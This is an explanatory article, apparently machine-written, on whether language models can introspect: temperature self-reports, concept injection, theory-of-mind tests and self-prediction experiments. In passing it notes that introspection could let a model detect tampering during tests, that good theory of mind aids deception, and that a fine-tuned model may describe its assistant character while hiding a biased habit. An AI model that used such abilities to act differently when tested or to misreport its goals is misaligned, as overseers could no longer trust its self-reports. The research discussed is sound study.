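# Machine introspection: what AI systems can report about themselves and their goals

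## What does it mean for an AI system to introspect?

Machine introspection is the capacity, real or supposed, of an AI system to report on its own internal states. Researchers study whether such reports are accurate and whether they come from the states they describe. They mostly study large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If a user asks a chatbot why it chose an answer, how sure it is or what it is trying to achieve, it will produce a reasonable-sounding reply, which may be true, false or true only by luck. If developers could rely on such replies, they could easily check a system's goals by asking about them.

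Introspection has no agreed definition, and philosophers and psychologists still dispute what it is in people, as Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) points out. Some tie it closely to consciousness, and others think it is largely an illusion. Researchers studying language models mostly set consciousness aside and ask the narrower question of whether anything happening inside a model affects what it reports.

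### From text to activations and back to text

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network replaces each token with a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the current numbers and adds the result back in, and this running sum, called the residual stream, carries information from one layer to the next. Researchers call the numbers computed along the way activations. Training sets the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers that then stay the same from one conversation to the next, whereas activations are new for every input. People who speak of a language model's "internal states" usually mean its activations.

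The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling step then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. The software appends that token to the text, and the computation runs again for the next one. At each step the network can use both the text and the activations, the numbers it computed at earlier positions. A later word can therefore depend on earlier activations not shown in the text, and the question of whether a model can introspect depends largely on this.

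A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If z_i is the score of token i, the probability of drawing it is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the higher-scoring one is chosen 98% of the time at a temperature (T) of 0.5, 88% at T = 1 and 79% at T = 1.5. Text therefore becomes less predictable and odder as the temperature rises. The network never receives T as an input, because the sampling step applies it after the last layer.

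### How training shapes self-description

In the first and longest phase of training, a model learns only to predict the next token. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not follow instructions, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows roughly how these phases compare in size. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the family's seven-billion-weight base model learned from about 6 trillion tokens in the main phase alone. To make the "Think" version, the developers fine-tuned the base model, which means they trained it further on a smaller and more specific collection, in this case some 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two other models. They then used about 200,000 pairs of replies for preference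 optimisation, followed by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

In the older method of preference optimisation, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several replies to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Each training item contains a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one, and training adjusts the weights to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

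Changing all the weights takes a lot of computing power, so toolkits such as the one in *AlignTune* (2026) also offer LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For example, a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can modify it by adding the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the original. Researchers can use LoRA to give a model a known habit, or to remove one, and then ask the model about itself.

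Training makes self-reports harder to interpret. Books and internet text are full of people describing their own thoughts, so a base model learns what introspection sounds like whether or not it can introspect. Post-training then teaches it to speak as an assistant. Olmo's post-training included imitating the reasoning of two other models, so what the "Think" version writes about how it reached an answer may reflect those models as much as its own internal processes.

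### Where a true self-report can come from

A self-report is any statement a model makes about itself. Many true self-reports do not involve introspection. Most disputes in the field are about which of four sources a given report came from.

A model may describe itself correctly by repeating something it learned in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that says it is a transformer-based language model. It would still say this if someone changed its architecture.

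A model's report about itself may also come from re-reading its own output. For example, if a user has "jailbroken" a model, or talked it out of its safety rules, the model may notice because its earlier replies look strange. Anyone else reading the conversation could notice the same thing.

Inference from the input is easier to overlook. Suppose a user asks for the population of an obscure village in 1911 and the model replies that it is unsure. The reply may be right only because such questions are hard for everybody. A model could give the same reply based on the wording of the question, without ever assessing its own uncertainty.

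Introspection requires a self-report to depend on an internal state, meaning some activation that carries information neither the text nor general knowledge supplies. To test for this, a researcher can hold the text constant, change the internal state and see whether the report changes. If it does, the report is what Lindsey calls grounded. A plausible self-report that does not come from the state it claims to describe is a confabulation. Confabulations can be accurate, so checking accuracy alone will not detect all of them.

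### People who misreport, and programs that inspect themselves

Psychologists found the same problem in people half a century ago. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons. When asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

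Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by consulting a theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice. Another of their studies supports this more directly. They gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with a description of a baby's messy crib removed from some copies. Removing it made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. Yet 86% of those who had read the description thought it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it, and so could only guess, predicted almost exactly the same effect. On this view, even correct explanations come from such a theory, when it happens to fit the case.

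They acknowledged that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that none of the studies shows that people could never be accurate about their mental processes. The interpretation of the stocking study is still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) contends that the sceptical readings misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about.

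Computer scientists approached the subject by building self-inspection into programs. Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*, showed how to construct a system that can reason about its own inferential processes, an idea that became known as reflection. A program in a reflective language can work on its own execution as well as its data. des Rivières (1983), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, explains this with 3-LISP, a dialect of the programming language LISP. In 3-LISP, a running program can obtain data structures that describe its normally hidden state (what its variables currently stand for and what it will do with the next result) and use them to change how it runs. Batali (1983), in *Computational Introspection*, argued that intelligent systems need an ability like this, because without it they cannot represent some of the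 problems they must solve.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, listed what a robot should be able to observe about itself. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (McCarthy, 1995), the robot's knowledge consists of logical sentences, and it adds new sentences about its own state by observing itself. It should observe its intentions, its goal structure and how it arrived at its beliefs, and be able to answer questions such as "Why don't I believe P?" In the abstract of a companion piece, *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) conceded that programs with much of this ability did not yet exist.

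In 3-LISP, the link between state and description holds by design. Nobody designed a self-inspection routine into a language model. If a model has one, it is a by-product of training, so researchers have to test for it experimentally and say what would count as finding it.

### A lightweight definition and a model's temperature

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) make the most permissive of the current proposals. They count a self-report as introspection if what it says about the model's inner workings is accurate and those workings helped cause the report. Unlike traditional accounts, theirs does not require introspection to be immediate, with nothing outside the mind standing between people and their own thoughts, or privileged, with nobody else having the same access.

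The definition is loose, but it still excludes many self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description had six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. They attribute the whole description to mimicry of human writers. They allow that a charitable reader could match some of the steps to processes in the network, but see no good reason to think that those processes caused the description.

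Their positive case is a model reporting its own sampling temperature. They chose temperature because humans have no such setting, so the model cannot be repeating human reports of it, and because the user sets it afresh each time, so its current value cannot be a fact from training. When they asked the older Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and some replies confused the setting with body temperature. After they told the model that it did have such a setting, it sometimes answered correctly at 0.5, but at 1.5 it could ramble without reaching an answer. It worked better to have the model write a short sentence about elephants, then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described this as simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5 it wrote "Relentless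 hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", noted the unconventional imagery, and answered HIGH.

The temperature affects the style of the sentence, the model reasons about that style, and that reasoning produces its report. Comșa and Shanahan therefore count this as a minimal but genuine case of introspection. They present it as an illustration of the concept. They mention that the model's judgement is not always right, but do not measure how often it is.

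The objection that this is only re-reading may apply to people too. Some philosophical views hold that people work out their own mental states with the same tools they use to work out other people's. A model that reasons in a hidden "inner monologue" before replying would do all of this re-reading out of the user's sight.

### What an outsider could do equally well

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, find this too generous. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and, when the person wakes, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The answer would be accurate and causally linked to the person's bodily state, but no one would call it introspection, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

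One definition of introspection in AI is a process that yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than a third party could obtain it with the same amount of computation or less. This is a version of privileged access, the requirement that a system have information about itself that an outside observer lacks. The definition limits the third party's computation because, with enough effort, an outsider with full access to a network could work out almost anything about it. A model would qualify if it could report, with little computation, something that outsiders would need a computationally demanding probe to discover. A model that judges its sampling temperature by rereading its own text would not qualify, even if it did so in an inner monologue, since a third party could prompt it for a sentence and judge the temperature from that.

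They then re-ran the temperature test on four newer models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or simply a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). Three runs per combination produced 567 sentences for each model. Whatever the real temperature, every model nearly always answered HIGH after writing a crazy sentence and LOW after writing a factual one. Three of the four also answered HIGH more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants.

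In a second study, Song and colleagues tested directly whether models have privileged access to their own temperature. They used sentences written at low (0.5 and below) or high (1.5 and above) temperatures. In one setting, a model judged its own temperature just after writing a sentence. In the others, either the same model or a different one judged the temperature from the prompt and the finished sentence. Accuracy was no better than chance in any setting, and models judged themselves no more accurately than they judged other models.

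Although the network never receives the temperature, a model could have had an advantage here, because it had computed a probability for every word before the sampler drew one, and at high temperatures the sampler draws improbable words more often. A model that kept track of how improbable its own words were would have information that a different model could only estimate. The study found no sign of this advantage. However, it could not use the original Gemini models, which Google had withdrawn, and Comșa and Shanahan had picked Gemini Pro 1.0 because its writing varied more with temperature than its successor's did. If newer models write much the same sentence at 0.3 and at 1.7, both the model and the outsider have less evidence to use. Chance-level accuracy also counts against saying that these four models introspect in the lightweight sense, since the lightweight definition requires accurate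 reports too.

The requirement defines introspection by comparison with outsiders, which has the odd result that a model could stop introspecting because somebody invented a more efficient probe, even if nothing inside the model had changed. Song and colleagues say they aim to capture the features that matter in practice, and do not claim to capture every intuition. If we want introspection so that we can do without an external evaluator, it does seem right to ask whether that evaluator would have done just as well.

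*Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024) also includes privileged access in its definition. It adds that changing the model's behaviour should change its self-description, and that training the model on a new self-description should change its behaviour. This definition is more a specification for a future system than a test of present ones.

### Routes through the network

Lindsey defines introspection by what happens inside the network, using four criteria for a model's description of its own state. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have led to a different description. The state must influence the description internally, not through words the model has already written. Finally, the description must come from a metacognitive representation, an internal state that registers the fact about the model's own state before the model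 puts it into words.

The temperature example passes the second criterion, at least sometimes for Gemini Pro 1.0. It fails the third because the temperature setting affects the model's report only through the sentence about elephants, so anyone who reads that sentence has all the information the model used.

The fourth criterion is needed because a reply can meet the other three without the model having recognised its internal state before replying. Suppose researchers stimulate a model's network so that it tends to say the word "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins, as almost any answer would, with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies "love". The reply is accurate, it depends on the internal state, and the influence did not pass through earlier text, but the model need not have recognised anything until the word came out. Lindsey proposes asking a question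 that the impulse to say "love" cannot answer by itself, such as whether the model notices any unexpected thought. Concept injection uses this approach. Researchers add the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. Lindsey grants that such experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that privileged access is necessary for introspection but deny that it is sufficient. Everything a language model does is a computation over its hidden activations. When a model labels a film review as negative, it computes the label from those activations, and nobody takes this as evidence that it introspects on its representations of sentiment. So a report that depends on an internal state may be ordinary processing. They also require second-order computation, meaning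 that the report must come from a second-order representation, an internal state that represents something about another internal state, such as "my answer was produced by guessing".

One illustration comes from reflection in programming languages. All programs use the values in their memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. The question is whether a language model ever does this. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an activation vector passes some threshold could detect tampering very reliably, and through a direct causal path, without representing the state as a state. Counting correct answers cannot distinguish that rule from real self-monitoring. Researchers would need tests on which the two would give different results and, in the end, evidence about how the network is organised.

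A model that reported its temperature correctly would therefore not convince Singh and colleagues that it was introspecting. It could infer the temperature from the sentence it had written, and even a model with direct access to the setting might only be reacting to it.

How much this strictest condition matters depends on what the model's report is for. A smoke alarm is useful even though it has no concept of fire, and the threshold rule would likewise be enough if developers want a warning that something has interfered with a model's activations. But such a rule tracks one quantity and gives no information about any other, whereas a system that represented its own states might be able to answer questions that nobody had tested it on. Singh and colleagues object that phrases like "introspective awareness" encourage readers to assume this stronger kind of introspection, though they do not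 accuse the researchers they criticise of claiming it.

A workable middle course is to define "introspection" as reporting or using information about one's own internal states that was obtained from those states. This definition excludes the thermometer, the learned sentence about transformers and the poem. It leaves open whether an outsider could have done as well and whether a second-order representation was involved. Experiments can investigate these two questions separately.

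### Three kinds of question to put to a model

The definitions also differ in what a model is supposed to report on. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes policy introspection from mechanistic introspection. A model's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each next word a after a text s. Policy introspection means computing a fact about the policy directly, such as the second word of the answer the model would give, without first generating that answer. Mechanistic introspection means computing a fact that also involves the model's weights, θ, such as which activations or circuits are active. A model might be fairly good at the first and very bad at the second, just as people can say what they would order in a restaurant without knowing anything about their neurons.

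McCarthy's list is the more natural guide for anyone who wants to know what a system is doing, and it leads to three kinds of question. The first kind concerns present states, such as what the model is representing or how uncertain it is. These questions are the easiest to study because an experimenter can set an activation and know what the right answer should be.

Another kind of self-report concerns the reasons for a decision, as in the nylon stockings experiment. Li imagines a medical model that diagnoses acid reflux because the user suggested it, although the clinical evidence points elsewhere. An honest explanation would mention the suggestion. To check the explanation, a researcher has to change the suggestion and see whether the diagnosis changes. This takes more work than reading an activation and gives a less complete answer.

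The last kind concerns lasting dispositions and goals, meaning what the model tends to do across many situations, including ones it has never encountered. Several things make these hard to report accurately. A disposition is stored in the weights and may not be represented in any activation during a given conversation, so even excellent access to its current internal states might not help a model report it. Developers also train models on statements about the models' values, so a model has a learned answer to questions about its values whether or not that answer is true. And the behaviour that would show whether a report is accurate may occur only in circumstances that no one has thought to test.

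## How does introspection differ from modelling other agents' minds?

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to agents and predict their behaviour from them. People rely on outward evidence to do this, since they can't observe another person's thoughts directly. Theory of mind and introspection are easy to confuse in a language model, because a model that is good at working out what an agent in its position would think can apply that skill to itself, and the resulting self-report will sound like introspection.

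### How researchers test for theory of mind

The classic test involves a character who is wrong about something. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) retell a well-known version in *Agentic Large Language Models*. Maxi and his mother keep some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. The question is where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home.

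The answer is the blue cupboard. To get it, a child has to distinguish where the chocolate is from where Maxi thinks it is, and use his outdated belief to predict what he will do. A child who only keeps track of the chocolate will point to the green cupboard. In the original study, from 1983, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. A good test also needs a matching story in which Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate. The right answer is then the green cupboard, so a child or a program that has only learned to name the first cupboard gets it wrong.

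Before large language models, researchers built systems specifically to model other agents. In "Machine Theory of Mind" (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network to watch simple artificial agents move around small grid worlds and predict what they would do next. The network learned to predict the behaviour of agents with false beliefs about where things were. It only modelled other agents, and its training did not require it to describe itself.

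In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic false-belief tests designed for children, which was surprising because nobody had trained the models for this. Tomer Ullman soon showed that small changes to the tests could make the models fail. In one standard task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 could pass the original task and still attribute a false belief to the character in the altered one. For a later study by Kosinski, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

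Newer models do better. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the best ones match people on static tests, but that small changes to a test can still disrupt their performance and that they do not always act on their predictions. In their example, a language model playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock may predict rock perfectly and then play scissors, whereas a person who noticed the pattern would play paper.

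Even when a model passes theory-of-mind tests robustly, how it does so may have little to do with minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked for the parts of a network that produce the answer, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They studied attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier positions in the text. They ran the model on two closely matched prompts, copied the output of one head from one run into the other, and measured how far the answer shifted. Some heads in the middle layers responded to whether a character's belief had gone out of date. Heads in later layers then fetched the answer.

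The same middle-layer heads performed this function when the story had no believer in it. In one version, a photographer photographs a food truck on Elm Avenue, the owner drives it to Juniper Lane, and the model has to identify the truck's location in the photograph. Another version used a few lines of Python, in which `b = a.copy()` keeps the old values when `a` changes and `b = a` does not. Across all heads, the pattern of effects correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and at 0.87 between beliefs and code. Sahin and colleagues also added the average difference in activations between outdated and up-to-date photographs to the network while it processed belief stories. This changed its answers about as much as the difference computed from belief stories did.

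The model seems to have a general method for detecting when a record no longer matches the world, and to treat Maxi's belief as another record. The stories came from only three templates, and Sahin and colleagues do not rule out additional circuits specific to beliefs. Still, the result parallels Singh and colleagues' concern about introspection, that a model can give the right answer about a mental state without representing it as one.

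### What each kind of research has to go on

The writer of a false-belief story decides what its characters believe, so researchers know the right answer from the start, and the text contains everything a reader needs to work it out. In research on introspection, the right answer depends on what the model is representing. That is a fact about its activations, which researchers have to measure or, as in concept injection, create. If the text alone is enough to work out the answer, the item is useless as a test of introspection, because an outsider could have answered too.

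| | Theory of mind | Introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the model needs | What characters see, say and do | Internal states that the text does not reveal |
| Ground truth | The writer of the story sets it | Researchers measure it in the network or put it there |
| Controls | True-belief stories, transparent containers, photographs | Trials with an unaltered network, outside observers, questions about another model |
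| Typical errors | Reporting the facts instead of the belief, or assuming a false belief where there is none | Confabulation, or inferring the answer from the text |
| Use in safety work | Predicting how models will treat users and other agents | Finding out what a system represents or pursues |

Introspection and theory of mind can each help or harm safety. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) points out that a model with a poor theory of mind might fail to understand the perspective of a user with harmful intent. But a model also needs a good theory of mind to deceive people well. Introspection could help developers see what a system is doing, but it could also let the system detect that somebody is tampering with its activations, which developers may not want it to know during a test.

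### Four theories of self-knowledge

Philosophers disagree about how knowing one's own mind relates to knowing other people's. Their theories are about humans, so the predictions for machines here are extrapolations.

The mind may contain a dedicated mechanism for monitoring its own states, a view Singh and colleagues associate with Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich. If a language model had one, researchers should be able to find parts of the network that serve self-reports and do little else. Disabling them would make the model worse at describing itself without affecting its answers about other agents' beliefs, such as Maxi's. Some models might be good at introspection but bad at modelling other minds, or the reverse. The model should also describe itself more accurately than an outsider who has only the text.

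Peter Carruthers holds that people know their own minds indirectly, through the same inferences they use on others. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's study, in which shoppers explained their choice of stockings by citing plausible causes. A model that worked this way would make the same mistakes about itself as about a similar model, and its accuracy about itself would rise and fall with its accuracy about others. It could still know more about itself than others do if it had more evidence, such as a chain of reasoning that users never see. But an outsider who could read that reasoning should do equally well.

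According to simulation theory, which van Duijn and colleagues illustrate with the work of Alvin Goldman, people predict what someone else will do by imagining themselves in the same situation and seeing what they would think or want. A model that worked this way would be best at predicting models similar to itself, and its mistakes about others would be biased towards its own behaviour. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes a similar approach used in robots, a "Consequence Engine" that lets a robot predict the results of its own actions and then uses this ability to predict what another agent will do. Van Duijn and colleagues doubt that simulation makes literal sense for a language model, which has no body or emotional life to simulate with.

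A model might also learn about itself through simulation. If someone asks how it would answer a question, it could run much of the computation that would produce the answer and report the result. Singh and colleagues accept that this would give the model privileged access, since an outsider cannot run that computation. They deny that it would be introspection in their strict sense, because the process need not represent the model's states as states.

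On Alex Byrne's account, which needs even less machinery, people answer "do I believe p?" by considering whether p is true. A model asked whether it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia could work out which city is the capital and put "I believe" in front of the answer. If researchers then trained it on documents saying that the capital is Sydney, its report should change along with its belief, with no extra training in self-description. The report would be grounded even though the model never examined itself. But this method is little help with the questions that matter most for safety, because considering whether Canberra is the capital cannot reveal why a model took a bribe in a simulation or whether someone has altered its activations.

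These theories can all be partly right, in people and in machines. A model might answer questions about its beliefs the way Byrne describes and questions about its motives the way Carruthers describes. So evidence about how a model produces one kind of self-report does not settle how it produces another.

### Testing self-knowledge and theory of mind in the same models

If models used the same skill for introspection and for modelling other agents, those that were good at tracking other agents' knowledge should also be good at tracking their own. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested this with a text game on 28 language models released since May 2024. The model plays with a teammate against two opponents. Characters enter and leave a room and move objects between containers, and at the end the host announces who will have to name the contents of one container.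 A correct answer earns a point. Before the answer is given, the model can ask someone what is in the container or tell someone what is in it, either of which loses half a point, or it can pass without losing any points.

In the other-minds condition closest to Maxi's case, the teammate was out of the room when somebody swapped the container's contents, so the model should tell the teammate what is in it now. In the self-knowledge condition, the model's own character has left the room while others are still inside. The contents may have changed without the character's knowledge, so the model should ask what is in the container. Ackerman balanced the scenarios so that always choosing the same action would give 50% accuracy.

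Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task when they had to choose an action immediately. The best recent models matched humans at judging others' knowledge and intentions, but no model did notably better than chance at judging its own knowledge. A model's score for self-knowledge also did not correlate with its score on any other task. The ten human participants found all the conditions about equally easy.

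Ackerman then checked whether the models had failed to turn what they knew into a good move. Six of them answered one-word questions about the same scenarios instead of playing. They were right 95% of the time about whether the teammate knew the contents and 99.7% of the time about what a mistaken teammate believed, but only 61.5% of the time about whether they themselves knew the contents. In a separate control, when a plain list of who knew what replaced the story, average accuracy in the self-knowledge condition rose from 53% to 92%.

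Writing out their reasoning first helped models a great deal, and some then reached human level even on self-knowledge. But Van Duijn and colleagues report that on other theory-of-mind tests, accuracy tended to fall as the reasoning grew longer. The results may differ because the tests require different skills. Ackerman's game requires players to keep track of many comings and goings, which is easier in writing.

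The gap between self and other is only weak evidence against Carruthers. The story describes the swap when the teammate misses it, but leaves out whatever happened when the model's own character is the one out of date. The model then has to realise that it may have missed something, which may be harder for reasons that have nothing to do with the self. The task also does not require access to activations, since a careful reader could work out from the text alone that the player might be ignorant. It measures whether a model can think of itself as one agent among others, with a limited view, which a model could do without being able to introspect.

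### Asking an injected model about another model

Concept injection allows a more direct comparison, because the researcher makes a change inside the network that the text does not reveal. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used it on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In the first-person condition, a researcher tells the model that half of the trials will include an injected "thought" and asks whether it detects one. In the third-person condition, the model reads a transcript in which a researcher has the same conversation with another AI model, and judges whether that other model received an injection. The transcript stops before the other model answers, so it contains no clue.

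Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into the model doing the reading. If it could detect and locate the injection, it should have had no more reason than usual to suspect one in the other model. But at many layers, the injection made it report one in the other model as often as in itself, and sometimes more often. At these layers, a "yes" about itself is poor evidence of introspection, since the injection may just make the model more willing to agree to questions of this type. The models still nearly always gave the right answer to most plain questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, so the injection did not make them agree to everything.

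But with stronger injections into some earlier layers of Qwen, around layers 20 to 35, the model reported injections in itself clearly more often than in the other model. An earlier version of the paper took this first-person advantage as evidence of "direct access", meaning that the model did not have to infer its state.

Lederman and Mahowald later lost confidence in that interpretation. The third-person prompt was much longer than the first-person one because it contained a whole transcript, so they wrote first-person prompts of similar length. In these, the model read a conversation "between a researcher and yourself" and judged whether it had received an injection. Detection at the early layers fell to about the level of the third-person condition. The length or layout of the prompt seemed to explain the original gap better than the difference between self and other.

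Lederman and Mahowald also tried the reverse, a short third-person prompt that addressed the model as "you, Qwen" and asked about thoughts injected into a separate participant called "Chat". The model reported injection far more often than with the long prompt, but often still significantly less than in the first-person case. This gap supports direct access, but they give it limited weight because the results change so much with the wording and because the prompt uses an unfamiliar speaker role. The results suggest that there may be a first-person advantage at some layers, but that it is smaller and less stable than it first appeared.

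The model may detect that something is odd and then attribute it to whichever system the question is about. That would fit the high third-person rates, which would then reflect more than a habit of agreeing. It would also mean that the model had some information about its internal state but lacked the information that the state was its own.

### Zakharova's objections

The philosopher Daria Zakharova thinks this further information is essential. In *Missing the Subject*, she raises three objections to attributing introspection to language models and regards each as sufficient by itself. She mainly criticizes the "lightweight" approach of Comșa and Shanahan, which she groups with a similar proposal by the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish.

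Zakharova argues first that introspection requires a subject that persists, and that language models do not have one. Even philosophers who doubt that there is a self, such as Derek Parfit, require the right causal links between a person's earlier and later mental states, for example through memory. She contends that a chatbot's only continuity is a written record of the conversation, which the system rereads at every step. She compares the chatbot's persona to a fictional character with a diary, and argues that such a character is not introspecting, however rich the diary is.

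This underestimates what connects one step to the next. While writing a reply, a model can use activations from earlier positions as well as the words. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before the reply began, detection rates hardly changed at most layers, although nothing in the text showed that there had been an injection. So there is some internal continuity, at least over a short stretch, though this doesn't settle whether there is a subject in Parfit's sense. Zakharova allows that someone might accept a subject that exists only for a moment, so she does not rely on this objection.

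Her second objection concerns a mistake that introspection is supposed to rule out. People can mistake boredom for hunger. But, as the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker observed, it makes no sense for someone who feels hunger in the usual way to think, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. On a widely held view, this immunity depends on the source of the information. For example, a person can feel only their own limbs move from the inside, so they do not need to work out whose limbs are moving.

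Zakharova applies this to the model that estimated its sampling temperature by rereading its sentence about elephants. She imagines a person who rereads a paragraph they wrote and concludes from its muddled style that the writer was anxious. They could reach the same conclusion about a stranger's paragraph. The model's evidence is also public text that would equally support a judgement about another system, so the model can sensibly ask whether the high temperature is its own. Zakharova proposes checking whether models judge their own output better than other models' output. Song and colleagues had models judge the temperature of both and found they did no better on their own, so the evidence supports her on this example.

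Public text cannot explain every self-report. In concept injection, for example, the model's answers differ depending on whether a researcher has injected a concept into its activations, even though the prompt is the same. Activations also seem to be the right kind of source for introspection, because a network cannot read another network's activations. If a self-report really came from them, it would rest on information that could only be about the system itself.

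The third-person results complicate this reply, because the injected models did attribute injections to another system. Immunity rules out mistaking someone else's state for one's own, but Zakharova notes that it is compatible with failing to recognise one's own state, as in thought insertion, a psychiatric symptom in which patients experience their thoughts as someone else's. An injected model that reports an injection in another system makes roughly this mistake. Although the mistake does not violate immunity, a system that cannot reliably tell whose state it has detected falls well short of what people ordinarily mean by self-knowledge. Researchers could test immunity directly by injecting one model, showing its conversation to an unaltered model and checking whether the unaltered model claims the injection as its own.

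The third objection is that the lightweight approach counts too many systems as introspective. Kammerer and Frankish define introspection as representing one's own current mental states in a way that can guide behaviour. Zakharova describes a smart heating system whose thermostats monitor every room, adjust the temperature and send updates to the owner's phone. Nobody would say it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that room temperatures are not mental states. Zakharova replies that their definition does not require a system to represent its mental states as mental, so the monitoring process could be identical whether it tracks mental states or room temperatures.

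This is a good argument against treating self-monitoring as evidence of consciousness or of a self. It is weaker against researchers who only want to know whether a report depends on an internal state, because they need reliable reports, and a system can produce those without having a self.

### When the self is a character

Post-training makes this harder by giving the model a character to speak as. Murray Shanahan, one of the two proponents of the lightweight definition, has described chatbots as role-playing. On this view, the network produces a helpful assistant much as a novelist produces a narrator, and any beliefs and desires the assistant expresses belong to that character rather than to the network. Zakharova uses this idea to argue that a character's introspective remarks are not evidence that the network introspects.

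Suppose a user asks an assistant whether it would help a student cheat in an exam. The network could answer by working out what an honest, helpful assistant would do, just as it works out where Maxi will look. This would be theory of mind applied to a character, with the answer phrased in the first person. The answer would probably be correct, because post-training has pushed the network's behaviour towards that character. Van Duijn and colleagues see a parallel with simulation theory, since the model takes up a perspective and produces what someone in that position would probably say.

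A human actor is easy to distinguish from the character, because the actor stops playing the role after the performance and has preferences that the character lacks. An AI assistant spends nearly all its time in its role, and the same network both predicts what the character would do and produces the character's behaviour. Predicting the character and predicting itself may therefore involve much of the same computation, and in ordinary conversations the two predictions match.

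Introspection and modelling the assistant character would give different answers when training has left the network with a habit that does not fit the character. Researchers can create such a case by fine-tuning a model to give slightly worse advice to certain users, without training it to describe this habit. If the model's self-description changes to match, the report depends on something that the fine-tuning altered. If the model still says it treats everyone equally, it is probably describing the assistant it is supposed to be. A developer who asks a model about its goals could likewise receive a well-informed answer about the character when the question was about the network.

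## Can a model predict its own behaviour better than an outside observer can?

An observer who had read enough of an assistant's conversations could probably describe the assistant character as well as the model can. The standard test of privileged access checks whether the model has anything to add, by comparing its predictions about itself with those of an outsider that has studied the same evidence. Some models have passed, but the result depends a good deal on the task and the choice of outsider.

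### The cross-trained observer test

The test uses two models, A and B, and measures which of them is better at predicting A.

1. Researchers give A a large number of prompts and record what it does.
2. They turn each record into a question about a hypothetical case, such as "If you were given this prompt, what would be the second letter of your reply?" The recorded behaviour supplies the correct answer.
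3. They fine-tune A on these questions and answers. Separately, they fine-tune B on the same record of A's behaviour.
4. They ask both models about new prompts. Neither model may write out A's reply before answering.

The self-advantage is the difference between the two scores:

self-advantage = (A's accuracy about A) − (B's accuracy about A).

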